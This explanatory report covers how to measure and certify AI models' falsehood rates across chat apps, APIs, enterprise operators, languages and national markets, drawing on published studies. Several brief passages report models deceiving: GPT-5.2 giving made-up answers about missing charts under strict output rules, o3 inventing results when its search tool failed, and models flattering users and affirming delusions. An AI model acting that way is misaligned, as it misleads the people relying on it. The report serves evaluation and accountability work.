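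A filter based only on what the user asked for would also miss false claims that the model adds unprompted. For example, a user may ask for a sales letter and get one with an invented market statistic. To catch these, the assessor has to include every answer that makes a claim about the real world, which gives another denominator. Whoever decides eligibility should not know the grader's verdict, because they could otherwise exclude an answer with an invented statistic by classifying it as creative writing.

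Attempts to provoke falsehoods belong in a separate rate because a few determined people can dominate the result. If 20 such attempts are added to the 300 factual questions and the model answers half of them falsely, the rate rises from 4% to 6.9%. It would rise again if a journalist or a rival spent a week attacking the model. The main rate should still include sincere users who are mistaken or stubborn. For example, a person who asks why the Great Wall is visible from the Moon has a false belief, and an answer that accepts the premise reinforces it.

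If the model declined 60 of the 300 factual questions, its 12 false answers are 4% of the questions but 5% of the 240 it tried to answer. The difference can be much larger. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini's error rate is 26% of all questions but 54% of those it attempted. Even the error rate on attempted questions falls if a model declines the hard ones, so a reader needs to see the share declined alongside either rate.

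The filter also makes mistakes, which usually make the measured rate of false answers too low. Suppose it admits 90% of the 300 fact-seeking requests and wrongly admits 10% of the other 700. The assessor then grades 340 answers, finds about 11 of the 12 false ones, and reports a rate of 3.2% instead of 4%. The assessor can estimate and correct this error by having people check a random sample of the admitted requests and another of the rejected ones.

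## Consumer chat, developer APIs and enterprise operators

Two surfaces can have different falsehood rates because people send them different requests or because the products are configured differently. A product's configuration consists of the instructions, tools, documents and settings it adds to the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model.

In the invented example, the API without search has a falsehood rate of 8% and English consumer chat has 2%. Suppose an assessor sends the chat users' requests through the API's configuration and finds that 5% of the answers are false. The gap then splits like this:

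8% − 2% = (5% − 2%) + (8% − 5%)

The configuration accounts for three points of the gap, since the requests stayed the same, and the harder requests that programmers send account for the other three. The developer could close only half the gap by giving the API the app's search tool and settings. Sending the API's requests through the app could give a different split, because search helps more with some requests than with others.

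### From request to answer

The model that answers a request depends partly on the product. When OpenAI released GPT-5, a router selected the model in ChatGPT, while API customers selected it themselves. One of their options was gpt-5-thinking-nano, a small, fast model made for developers. Without web access, it answered 11% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 31% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking answered five times as many correctly. "GPT-5" therefore referred to a different mix of models in ChatGPT than in the API. The mix also varies across products that use Claude, Anthropic's model family. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) reported that its Opus models served 54% of sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork, its agent for longer tasks.

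The product then adds instructions. OpenAI trains its models to obey the system's instructions over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. A bank can therefore tell its help-desk model to answer only from the bank's documents and pass other questions to staff, and customers should not be able to override this. That instruction would probably lower the falsehood rate, while an instruction to always sound confident would probably raise it.

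Many operators also have a program fetch documents for the model to read. Suppose a model errs in 1% of answers when it gets the right document and 10% when it doesn't. If the program finds the right document 95% of the time, the falsehood rate is 1.45%. If the program finds it 80% of the time, the rate is 2.8%. Two banks could therefore use the same model with the same instructions, and one could have nearly twice the falsehood rate of the other because its search index is worse. And if the right document is out of date, the model can repeat it accurately and still mislead the customer.

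Web search probably makes the largest difference for questions about recent or obscure facts. OpenAI said it worked on both cases, with and without browsing, because ChatGPT browses by default and many API queries do not. In its long-answer tests, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3, both with browsing on and with it off. That ratio compares two models, so it would stay the same if turning off search quadrupled the error rates of both. Comparing the model's offline SimpleQA score with its online long-answer results doesn't measure the effect of search either, because the questions and units differ. To measure it, an assessor has to run the same requests with search on and off and publish both error rates.

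A model's search tool can also fail. When OpenAI gave models questions that required browsing and made the tool fail, the older model o3 gave a deceptive answer 61% of the time, for instance by inventing what it could not look up, and gpt-5-thinking did so 11% of the time.

Apps and APIs can return different sources even when search works in both. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, put the same shopping questions to apps and APIs. ChatGPT's app showed mostly editorial and review sites, while its API showed more manufacturer and brand sites. Gemini's API showed many more forum and social media posts than its app. A certificate that only records "search on" is too vague, because a model that relies on a manufacturer's page may repeat the manufacturer's claims.

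API customers can often directly set a model's reasoning effort, the amount of work it does before it answers. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, varied this setting for four models on two multiple-choice tests. Effort made a significant difference in only one of eight comparisons, where GPT-5.4's accuracy varied by 2.2 points. The tests covered social bias and sentence completion, so effort may matter more for difficult factual questions.

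The required output format can greatly affect how often a model deceives. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 Thinking questions about charts after removing the charts. The model was deceptive in 54% of cases under lenient output rules and in 88.8% under strict ones, such as "Only output an integer". GPT-5.1 Thinking stayed at about 34% under both. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over admitting that it could not answer. People who chat with a model rarely impose such rules, but developers often do because their software has to read the output. An operator can reduce the problem by allowing "unknown" as a valid output.

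Answer length affects any rate counted per answer. If 1% of claims are false and errors occur independently, about 3% of a help desk's three-claim replies contain at least one false claim, compared with about 18% of a research tool's twenty-claim reports.

### The same questions in the app and the API

Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of chat apps and APIs so far. Between March and May 2026 they sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, through both the app and the closest matching API model. They asked every question from nine tests five times in the app and five times through the API, each time in a new chat. To keep model updates from distorting the comparison, they sent each prompt to the app and the API within seconds of each other. They also switched off personalisation and tools, but Gemini's app had no way to disable search, so they told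 it not to search.

The APIs were more accurate by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The two tests most directly relevant to falsehoods are TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and AA-Omniscience, scored here by the share of correct answers.

| System | TruthfulQA correct, API | TruthfulQA correct, app | AA-Omniscience correct, API | AA-Omniscience correct, app |
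|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 89.0% | 80.3% | 50.4% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 89.2% | 84.8% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.2% | 89.4% | 14.1% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.2% | 90.6% | 44.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 55.6% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 92.7% | 90.9% | 63.1% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 61.5% |

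On TruthfulQA, the average share of wrong answers was 8.0% through the APIs and over a third higher, at 10.9%, in the apps. GPT-5.3 Instant did much worse in the app, while Claude Opus scored the same in both. The AA-Omniscience results are harder to interpret, because a model that declines a question loses accuracy without giving a false answer. Gemini 3 Flash Fast scored almost ten points lower in the app, but some of that drop may have come from declining more questions.

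The cause of the gap is unclear. For five of the systems, Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the apps' hidden instructions to their API requests, and the average absolute gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings that control randomness had no significant effect on accuracy either. Other possible causes include routing, output filters and how each company runs its servers. The apps may also have used slightly different versions of the models, which outsiders cannot check.

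The experiment does not show that chat apps mislead people more often than APIs do. It removed web search, which apps commonly use and many API customers leave off. With search restored, an app could easily do better than an API on questions about current facts. The experiment also used standard test questions rather than real conversations.

Smaller studies found gaps in both directions. In *MaterialFigBENCH* (2026), a set of materials-science problems with figures, the ChatGPT app with GPT-4o solved eight problems that the API version always got wrong, and the reverse happened once. With GPT-5 there were only three such disagreements, two in the API's favour.

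*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories or delusions. Harmful behaviour included flattering the user and treating a delusion as true. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much of it through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. OpenAI had offered both API versions specifically for evaluating the chat models.

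A gap between API and web behavior can also open while the model's name stays the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports the scores that models gave a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it an average of 75 through the API and 72 on the web. By February 2026, the API average was still 75, but 13 of 15 web runs gave 0.

A certifier therefore can't measure one surface and apply a standard correction to get the rate for another. It should also grade the answers people received rather than rerun their requests. In Wang and colleagues' study, two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the APIs and 94.8% in the apps, so a rerun may be right where the original answer was wrong, or the reverse.

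### What people ask on each surface

Anthropic has published the fullest comparison of requests by surface. For *Economic primitives*, the January edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer chat product, and a million records from its own API, all from one week in November 2025. Claude classified the transcripts.

| | Claude.ai | Anthropic's API |
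|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 46% | 74% |
| User hands over a task with little back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |
| Computing and mathematical tasks | 36% | 52% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Teaching and coursework tasks | 16% | 4% |
| Arts, design and entertainment tasks | 11% | 6% |
| Task successful, in Claude's judgment | 67% | 49% |

These differences affect how many answers contain factual claims and who is there to notice a false one. A student who doubts an explanation can ask a follow-up question, while a program that sorts invoices overnight usually passes the model's output straight to other software.

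The success figures are not falsehood rates, because an answer can contain only true statements and still fail to fix a bug. A Claude.ai record is also a whole conversation, in which the user can correct the model, while an API record is one request and one answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. This difference probably explains some of the 18-point gap.

API use is also more concentrated in a few tasks than chat use is. Anthropic (2026) found that in February 2026 the ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic and 19% of Claude.ai conversations. Much of the API traffic came from Claude Code, which splits a coding job into many small requests, so an afternoon of programming can produce hundreds of API records, while a long medical conversation in the chat app counts as one record.

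The June edition looked at what Claude produced in chat and Cowork. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. More than 80% of the conversations that produced guidance were personal. Personal conversations rose from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more medical and investment questions. A certifier who sampled only weekdays would undercount these questions, which are among those where falsehoods matter most.

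The best public data on ChatGPT cover only individual users. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, puts guidance at 28.3% of conversations, writing at 28.1% and information-seeking at 21.3%. An assessor who counted only information-seeking would miss the many factual claims in guidance. Usage also includes multimedia, which OpenAI put at 7.8% of messages in a 2026 update.

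OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, extends the record to September 2026. It covers Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, and OpenAI reports on organisations separately. In an earlier release, OpenAI said it excluded deleted conversations, users who had opted out of model training and users who gave an age under 18. A certificate for "ChatGPT" based on this sample would therefore not cover users who say they are minors.

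OpenAI also changed how it draws the sample. For the 2025 study, it sampled conversations evenly and took one message from each. For the newer data, it samples messages evenly, so a conversation with fifty messages counts fifty times as much as one with a single message. OpenAI says this changes some of the shares, even though the people and their requests are the same.

None of these studies gives a certifier the usage mix for a whole model. Anthropic sampled a million records from each surface regardless of its size, so the samples show what people do on each surface but not each surface's share of total usage. Only the developer's own counts can show those shares, and the counts are incomplete.

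### Traffic a certifier cannot read

A developer may know how much traffic a customer sends but have no right to read it, or no copy of it. The table shows the usual arrangement, though individual contracts vary.

| Traffic | Does the developer know the volume? | Who has the text? | How a certifier could sample it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Yes | The developer | From logs, within the privacy terms |
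| API with ordinary retention | Yes | The developer, for a limited time, and the customer | From logs, if the contract allows it |
| Enterprise accounts and zero data retention | Yes, from billing | Mainly the customer | With the customer's help |
| Resale through a cloud provider | Partly, from payments | The customer, and perhaps the cloud provider | With the agreement of one of them |
| Downloaded open weights | No | Whoever runs the model | Only from operators who volunteer |

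Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the developer keeps no copy of the request or the answer after delivering the answer. Companies with medical or legal records often want such terms. With cloud resale, the customer deals with a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which runs the model on its own servers. Anthropic's API figures cover only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so they leave out cloud resale customers. Developers' own research has similar gaps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) excluded OpenAI's API and enterprise traffic, among other kinds.

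If the certifier knows the volume of the unread traffic, it can at least put limits on the overall rate. Let u be the unread share of answers and r the falsehood rate in the rest. The overall rate must lie between

(1 − u)r and (1 − u)r + u

because anywhere from none to all of the unread answers could be false. In the four-segment example, enterprise operators supply 5% of answers. If the certifier can read everything else, the overall rate is between 3.7% and 8.7%. If it can't read the API traffic instead, which is 20% of answers, the range is 2.15% to 22.15%. Those limits are too wide to be useful, though good evidence about similar traffic would narrow them. Suppose tests show that the API's rate is very unlikely to exceed 15%. The upper limit then falls to 5.15%.

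When people can download a model's weights, nobody knows its usage distribution u. The developer can count downloads, but one download may serve a hobbyist and another a hospital network. A certificate for an open-weight model can cover the developer's own surfaces or particular operators' products, but the certifier shouldn't claim that it describes all use of the model.

Sometimes a certifier can measure traffic without reading it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude use. Anthropic collected the data with its own privacy-preserving tool, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. A certifier could work in a similar way, but a company that wants a good rate would then control the data collection. The certifier would need to choose the sample at random, fix the grading instructions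 in advance and check that the company had used both.

An operator with zero data retention could run the certifier's grading program on its own servers. The program would pick answers at random, grade each one before the operator deletes it, and return only the counts. Nobody could recheck a disputed grade. The certifier could test whether the program still works by planting answers it already knows to be true or false and counting how many the program grades correctly. Operators who agree to this are probably more careful than those who refuse, so the certifier shouldn't use their combined rate to estimate the rate for those who refuse.

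### Four designs for the certificate

A certifier could set the certificate's boundary in at least four places, from the bare model to the finished product. The choice determines who is responsible for a falsehood and what the falsehood rate means.

| What is certified | Who answers for a falsehood | Main costs | What a buyer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in a reference configuration | The developer, for that configuration only | One graded sample per model version | How the model compares with others under the same setup |
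| Each first-party surface | The developer | A sample for each surface, and access to logs | How often that surface is wrong in its present use |
| Each operator's product | The operator | A sample for every product, repeated after major changes | How often that product is wrong |
| The model, with conditions for operators | The developer if the operator kept the conditions, otherwise the operator | Tests of many permitted setups, and checks on operators | What rate to expect from a product that keeps the conditions |

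A reference configuration gives every model the same instructions, tools, reasoning effort and requests. It is cheap, needs no private logs and can be ready before release. Its weakness, shared with the old laboratory test for cars, is that nobody uses the product under those exact conditions. Wang and colleagues argue that API results describe the configuration tested and don't transfer directly to the deployed product.

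A reference test may not put products in the right order. In one study, the correlation between the API and app rankings of seven systems averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, a broad exam on which every system scored between about 92% and 96%. A reference test can probably separate a good model from a poor one, but it shouldn't be used to choose between two close competitors.

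Certifying each first-party surface suits consumer chat well. The developer controls the router, the search tool and the hidden instructions, so it can fix most of what goes wrong. It also has the logs, and a sample drawn from them automatically includes the smaller models that take over when users reach their limits. A reference test would probably leave those models out.

The same design works less well for an API because its customers choose much of the configuration. Suppose half of the API's answers in the example come from one customer's coding tool, with a falsehood rate of 3%, and the other half come from everyone else, at 13%. The average is the 8% in the table, but no customer sees that rate. If the coding tool moved to another developer, the API's rate would rise to 13% without any change to the model. A company about to build a travel guide on the API would learn very little from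 the 8%.

That is the main reason to certify operators' products one by one, as AIUC and Bena and colleagues favour. The 1% error rate for enterprise operators could combine a bank that supplies 90% of the answers and gets 0.5% of them wrong with a travel agency that supplies the rest and gets 5.5% wrong. In that case, the agency's customers need to know its own error rate rather than the average.

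The cost of certifying each operator separately would fall hardest on small operators, because a small product needs about as many graded answers as a large one for the same precision. If each certificate took 5,000 graded answers, three first-party surfaces would need 15,000 and 400 operators would need two million. Each operator would also have to answer for errors in a model it can't inspect or retrain, so it would need a contract that lets it recover some of the loss from the developer.

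Conditional certification tries to avoid most of that expense. The certifier tests the model in a range of configurations and states which ones the certificate covers. For factual products, reasonable conditions would be:

- working web search or current documents
- a minimum level of reasoning effort
- an output format that lets the model say it doesn't know
- no instruction to hide uncertainty
- a list of subjects and languages that the tests covered

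Fixing some of these settings also makes testing manageable. There are 24 combinations of search (on or off), documents (present or absent), effort (three levels) and format (two kinds). If the conditions require search and a flexible format, six remain. The certifier could publish the highest of the six rates, which would protect buyers better than publishing the average.

The failed attempt to reproduce the apps' behaviour through API settings is a serious objection to this design. If visible settings don't fully determine accuracy, two operators can meet every condition and still have different falsehood rates. Conditions on the configuration also don't control which requests users send, and differences in requests account for three points of the six-point gap between chat and the API in the example. The certifier should grade real answers from a random selection of operators that meet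 the conditions. If their falsehood rates are well above the certified figure, the conditions are too loose.

A mix of approaches is probably best for a model deployed on several surfaces. The chat app gets its own certificate, and the API gets a conditional one. Operators whose products give answers that can do serious harm, such as medical or legal advice, get certificates for those products. The reference test remains useful for comparing models before release.

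Conditional certificates will produce disputes about blame. The bank should be held responsible if it turned off search to save money and the help desk then quoted last year's interest rate, or if search worked but the document the bank supplied was out of date. This fits the view of Evans and colleagues that whoever should have supplied the information plausibly bears the responsibility. But if the document was correct and the model misread it, the developer is at fault. Telling these cases apart requires a record of the model version, settings and documents behind each answer, which an operator can keep even if it deletes the conversation.

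## Languages and national markets

A developer could certify every surface separately and still leave many users unsure which rate applies to them. In the invented example, a single falsehood rate of 5% covers all consumer chat in languages other than English, including chat with people who write in Portuguese, Korean and Yoruba, and with people who share a language but live under different laws.

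### Prompt, user and facts

A certificate for "Spanish" could refer to the language of the prompt, the country the user is in, or the country the user is asking about. These usually coincide, so they are easy to treat as one.

Suppose tenants in Madrid, Mexico City and Texas each ask in Spanish how much their landlord can raise the rent next year. Their questions may be worded identically, but the correct answers differ because Spain ties increases during a lease to an official index, Mexico City limits them to the previous year's inflation, and Texas sets no limit. The user's location doesn't always determine the correct answer either, since someone in Texas may be asking about a flat their mother rents in Mexico City.

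Suppose an assessor collects 1,000 of these questions in Spanish, 500 from Mexico City, 300 from Madrid and 200 from Texas, each about the user's own home. A model that always gives Spain's rule is wrong on 70% of the questions overall, none of those from Madrid and all of those from Texas. A certificate for the American market could hide the errors in Texas. If Americans also ask 4,800 such questions in English and the model gets 2% of those wrong, its falsehood rate for the whole market is 5.9%.

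The grader needs to know where the user is. Otherwise, a grader in Madrid will accept the Spanish rule as a correct answer for a tenant in Texas. An API request may not include the user's location, in which case the model can ask for it or say which country its answer applies to. "In Spain, an official index limits rent increases" is true wherever the reader lives, though it doesn't help a tenant in Texas. If the answer omits "In Spain", the grader should mark it false for that tenant.

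### What studies have found by language

The widest estimate covers 30 languages. Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, had GPT-4 write 51,133 questions from Wikipedia articles, using each language's own edition, and put them to 11 small open models. A detector then compared each answer with the article and flagged the tokens (words or parts of words) that it judged to be hallucinated. Because the detector makes mistakes, they corrected its count:

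estimated rate = share of tokens flagged × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. If the detector flags 10% of tokens with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, the estimated hallucination rate is 8% of tokens.

The models' average rates ranged from about 7% to 12% of tokens. By language, the rate was lowest in Sindhi (5.83%) and highest in Hebrew (16.81%). Sindhi has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and Islam and colleagues found no correlation across the 30 languages between the rate and the amount of text available online.

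That doesn't show that Sindhi speakers get the most accurate answers. Each language had its own questions, and a small Wikipedia may produce easier ones. The precision figures came from passages in which GPT-4 had planted errors. Precision falls where errors are rarer, so the formula may overstate the rates, and by different amounts in different languages. Human annotators checked only five languages, all with plenty of text, because checking the rest was too expensive. In those five, estimates based on human labels had a correlation of 0.83 with those based on GPT-4's labels.

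Other studies found that models do worse in smaller languages. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, had models write biographies in 19 languages and found that hallucination rates differed, especially between languages with a lot of available text and those with little. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five open models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. Hallucination rates were consistently higher in the languages with less text, particularly Icelandic, where about 60% of the smallest model's answers contained at least one hallucination.

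Thoresen and Smart counted answers and Islam and colleagues counted tokens, but that difference probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Islam and colleagues found that models write longer answers in the languages they know best, so counting by answer should make English look worse, not Icelandic. Differences in the questions, models and detectors seem more likely causes.

The accuracy gap between languages also varies a lot between models. *KatotohananQA* (2025) is a Filipino version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On average, models answered 5.3% of the questions wrongly in English and 16.1% in Filipino. GPT-5 did equally well in both languages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 94.7% correctly in English and 68.5% in Filipino. If a service sends some requests to a weaker model, its Filipino users could lose far more accuracy than its English users.

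A model can score about the same in two languages but get different questions wrong in each. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested models on 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy in the two languages differed by no more than five points. Yet every model tested got between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other. Some of this is chance, but Wang and colleagues, using other tests, saw such reversals in only about 3% of repeated API runs. An assessor who has checked a model's answer in English therefore can't assume that its Persian answer is right.

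### The broadcasters' study

These studies used test questions and mostly tested models outside consumer products. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested the products people use. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them.

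The 45% includes answers with missing or misleading sources, the most common problem at 31% of answers, so it does not measure how many answers were false. The closest figure to that is the 20% of answers with a significant accuracy problem, a category that includes misquotation.

The accuracy figure varied by broadcaster from 8% to 40%, and the figure for problems of any kind from 26% to 67%. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers. If the true rate of problems of any kind were 45% for every broadcaster, sampling error would have put most of them between 36% and 54%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the range. But the differences could be due to how strictly journalists graded, or how easily the assistants could find a broadcaster's articles, as much as to language. EBU says the study was not designed to compare countries or languages.

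The press release from EBU (2025) said the problem "is not tied to language, market or AI assistant". The study found serious problems in every language tested, but it doesn't show that they were equally common in each. The rate also varied by assistant. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, twice the share of any other assistant.

The design also limits how far the rates apply to ordinary use. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few people do. The shared questions were mostly about international news, such as American tariffs and the war in Ukraine. Broadcasters could add questions about local affairs, but the EBU left those out of the headline rates. A Lithuanian asking about a Lithuanian pension reform might get much better or much worse answers than those in the headline results.

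Some answers differed between markets. Asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told the Canadian broadcaster Radio-Canada that the main targets were Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that the main target was the European Union. The assistants and requested sources also differed, so this comparison doesn't show what caused the answers to vary. But an assessor who graded only the Canadian answer would have missed any errors in the Belgian one.

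EBU has no comparable earlier figure for most of these markets. The BBC had run a similar study a few months before, and the share of answers to its questions that had significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. This is evidence of progress for one broadcaster's questions in English. EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, and it asked developers to publish their results regularly by language and market.

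### Why a translated exam is a poor substitute

Developers do publish some results by language, but these tend to be exam scores. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which it had professional translators put into 14 languages. The model answered 91.3% of the questions correctly in Spanish and 80.8% in Yoruba, with the other 12 languages between 88.0% and 91.0%. GPT-5 had scored 80.6% in Yoruba, so the newer model barely narrowed the gap.

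OpenAI did not split its results on representative ChatGPT prompts by language.

The exam scores are a useful warning about Yoruba, but they can't show how often ChatGPT's answers in Yoruba are false, because Yoruba speakers don't send it translated exam questions. MMLU includes American law and history, whereas someone in Ibadan is more likely to ask about Nigerian school fees or a local clinic. A model could pass the translated exam using information from English text and still have little information about Ibadan. The exam is also multiple choice, with four options per question, while a person asking about a clinic needs an open-ended answer and may write in dialect, leave out the accents or mix in English.

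Faults in a translated test can also exaggerate the gap between a model's performance in English and in other languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated by hand. A significant portion of the answers marked wrong in other languages resulted from errors in the translated questions, and some resulted from software that misread the model's answers.

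Local questions solve only part of this problem. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) asks in 19 Indic languages about Indian facts, which are much closer to the speakers' lives than American history. But a model translated every question from a common set, so Tamil and Punjabi speakers get the same questions about India, although they would probably ask about different states. The project first tried two other translation tools, which handled legal and political terms inconsistently. A certifier would have to check for the same fault, since a mistranslated legal term can change the correct answer.

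The certified rate for a language should come from a random sample of what its speakers asked the model. Translated tests are still useful for finding languages that need a closer look, and they may be the best option available before release.

### How a small language disappears

If a certificate weights languages by traffic, a language with little traffic has almost no effect on the result. Suppose Yoruba makes up 0.1% of all answers in the four-segment example and 30% of the Yoruba answers are false. Those false answers contribute 0.03 percentage points to the overall false-answer rate of 3.75%. If every Yoruba answer were false, the overall rate would rise only to 3.82%.

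The developer also has little reason to fix the problem. Cutting the falsehood rate in English chat from 2% to 1.9% would lower the overall rate by 0.055 percentage points, nearly twice as much as removing every falsehood in Yoruba. The assessor probably wouldn't notice the problem, because a random sample of 5,000 answers would contain about five in Yoruba.

Low traffic in a language may result from bad answers. Suppose a language starts with 1% of all answers, 30% of them false, and half of its users give up and switch to English, where 2% of answers are false. The overall rate of false answers falls by 0.14 points. If those users stop using the model instead, it falls by about 0.13 points. The model is no better in either case, and the people who switched may now be reading medical advice in a language they know less well.

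To check whether a product is pushing people away from their own languages, an assessor can compare the number of users in a country with the number of prompts in its languages. A product with millions of Nigerian users but hardly any prompts in Yoruba, Hausa or Igbo might be pushing those users to English. But English is Nigeria's official language and many people prefer to type in it, so the comparison only shows where to investigate. A survey of bilingual users, or a test in which they ask their own questions in both languages, would give better evidence.

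### The Digital Services Act

EU law already requires some companies to report the accuracy of their content moderation software by language. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires them to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of this software. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, must publish these indicators "broken down by each official language of the Member States". The requirement covers all 24 official EU languages, even if few people use the platform in one of them, such as Maltese.

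The duty concerns whether software correctly identifies posts that break the law or the platform's rules, so a platform could comply without publishing anything about whether a chatbot's answers are true. The duty is still a good precedent because lawmakers decided that an average over all languages was not enough.

The Council of the European Union's text of the Act requires very large platforms to report their monthly users for each member state and to consider "specific regional or linguistic aspects" in their yearly risk assessments. A certifier could likewise combine the two by measuring error rates by language and user numbers by country.

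The Digital Services Act did not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) addressed this problem before the first reports in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) later supplied a template with three measures (accuracy, precision and recall), and platforms must also describe how they calculated them. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), the EU's regime is the most developed, and others are likely to copy its structure.

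The first reports on the new template covered the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared these reports for the eight largest social media platforms.

| Platform | How it broke down its indicators | Overall accuracy | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | All 24 languages | 100% | 52% |
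| Instagram | All 24 languages | 100% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 99% | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Snapchat | By country | 84% | 95% |
| TikTok | By country | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (user content) | By country | 98.9% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | No breakdown | 92% | 93% |

Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn, saying elsewhere that it reported by country. Under either description, only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for every official language.

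Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of its content, so it used the country as a proxy. This works tolerably for Portugal, but in Belgium it combines Dutch, French and German, and it can't separate German in Belgium from German in Austria. A developer that keeps no record of language would have the same difficulty with a certificate, although a certifier with access to the text could detect the language from it.

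The YouTube row shows why the choice of measure needs care. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Most posts break no rule, so software that catches almost no offending posts can still be right about 99% of the time. Its recall, the share of offending posts that it catches, would be close to zero. Similarly, if 5% of answers are false, an automated grader that passes every answer is 95% accurate but catches no falsehoods.

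### Prompts in more than one language

Many people mix languages. A tenant in Texas may ask a question in Spanish and paste in a lease in English, or switch between the two within a sentence. Under the European Commission's template, platforms assign mixed-language content, such as a video with German speech and English subtitles, to the language of the part that breaks the rules. If both parts break them equally, the video counts under both languages, and if only the images do, it counts under neither.

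That rule wouldn't suit a falsehood rate. A true answer has no offending part, so the assessor couldn't assign it to a language or calculate each language's share of false answers. A suitable rule has to assign every request to a language, and it should do so before anyone grades the answer.

The language of the user's own words, ignoring pasted documents, is probably the best basis for classification. The tenant's question then counts as Spanish, although most of the text is English. Using the language of the answer would be simpler for graders, but it would hide failures to reply in the user's language. If someone asks in Yoruba and the model replies in English, the answer would count as English, and the results for Yoruba would look better than they are.

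When the user's own words thoroughly mix two languages, the assessor can put the request in a separate group or count it under both languages, as long as it counts only once in any overall rate. Large mixed groups, such as Hindi with English, may deserve their own rate, because a model that handles each language well may not handle the mixture well.

### Who can grade the answers

Some languages have very few content reviewers. INACH, a network of organisations that combat online hate, reports that Meta had 3,110 reviewers for Spanish, many of whom handled content from outside the EU, but six for Estonian, four for Latvian and one for Maltese. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had 6,354 people moderating EU content in the first half of 2024 and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Both companies are among the richest in the world and are legally required to report their staffing by language.

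Grading facts requires more expertise than moderation does. Under the European Commission's template, a moderator needs only level B2 in a language, roughly upper intermediate, to count as having enough expertise. Someone at that level can probably recognise a threat but may miss the difference between two terms in tenancy law. A grader also has to know, or be able to look up, the facts for the right country. A native speaker from Madrid could need as much help with the Texas question as someone who learned Spanish at school.

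Automated graders are weakest in many of the languages where human graders are scarce. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M^3*, found that models detected hallucinations best in English and worst in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested how well two open models check claims against evidence. Given the correct evidence, Llama was right about 80% of the time in English, 18% in Romanian and 25% in Greek. Machine translation into English raised its accuracy to 51% for Romanian and 64% for Greek. The other model, Qwen, gained much less from translation. Stronger graders may do better, but translating everything into English does not fully solve the problem.

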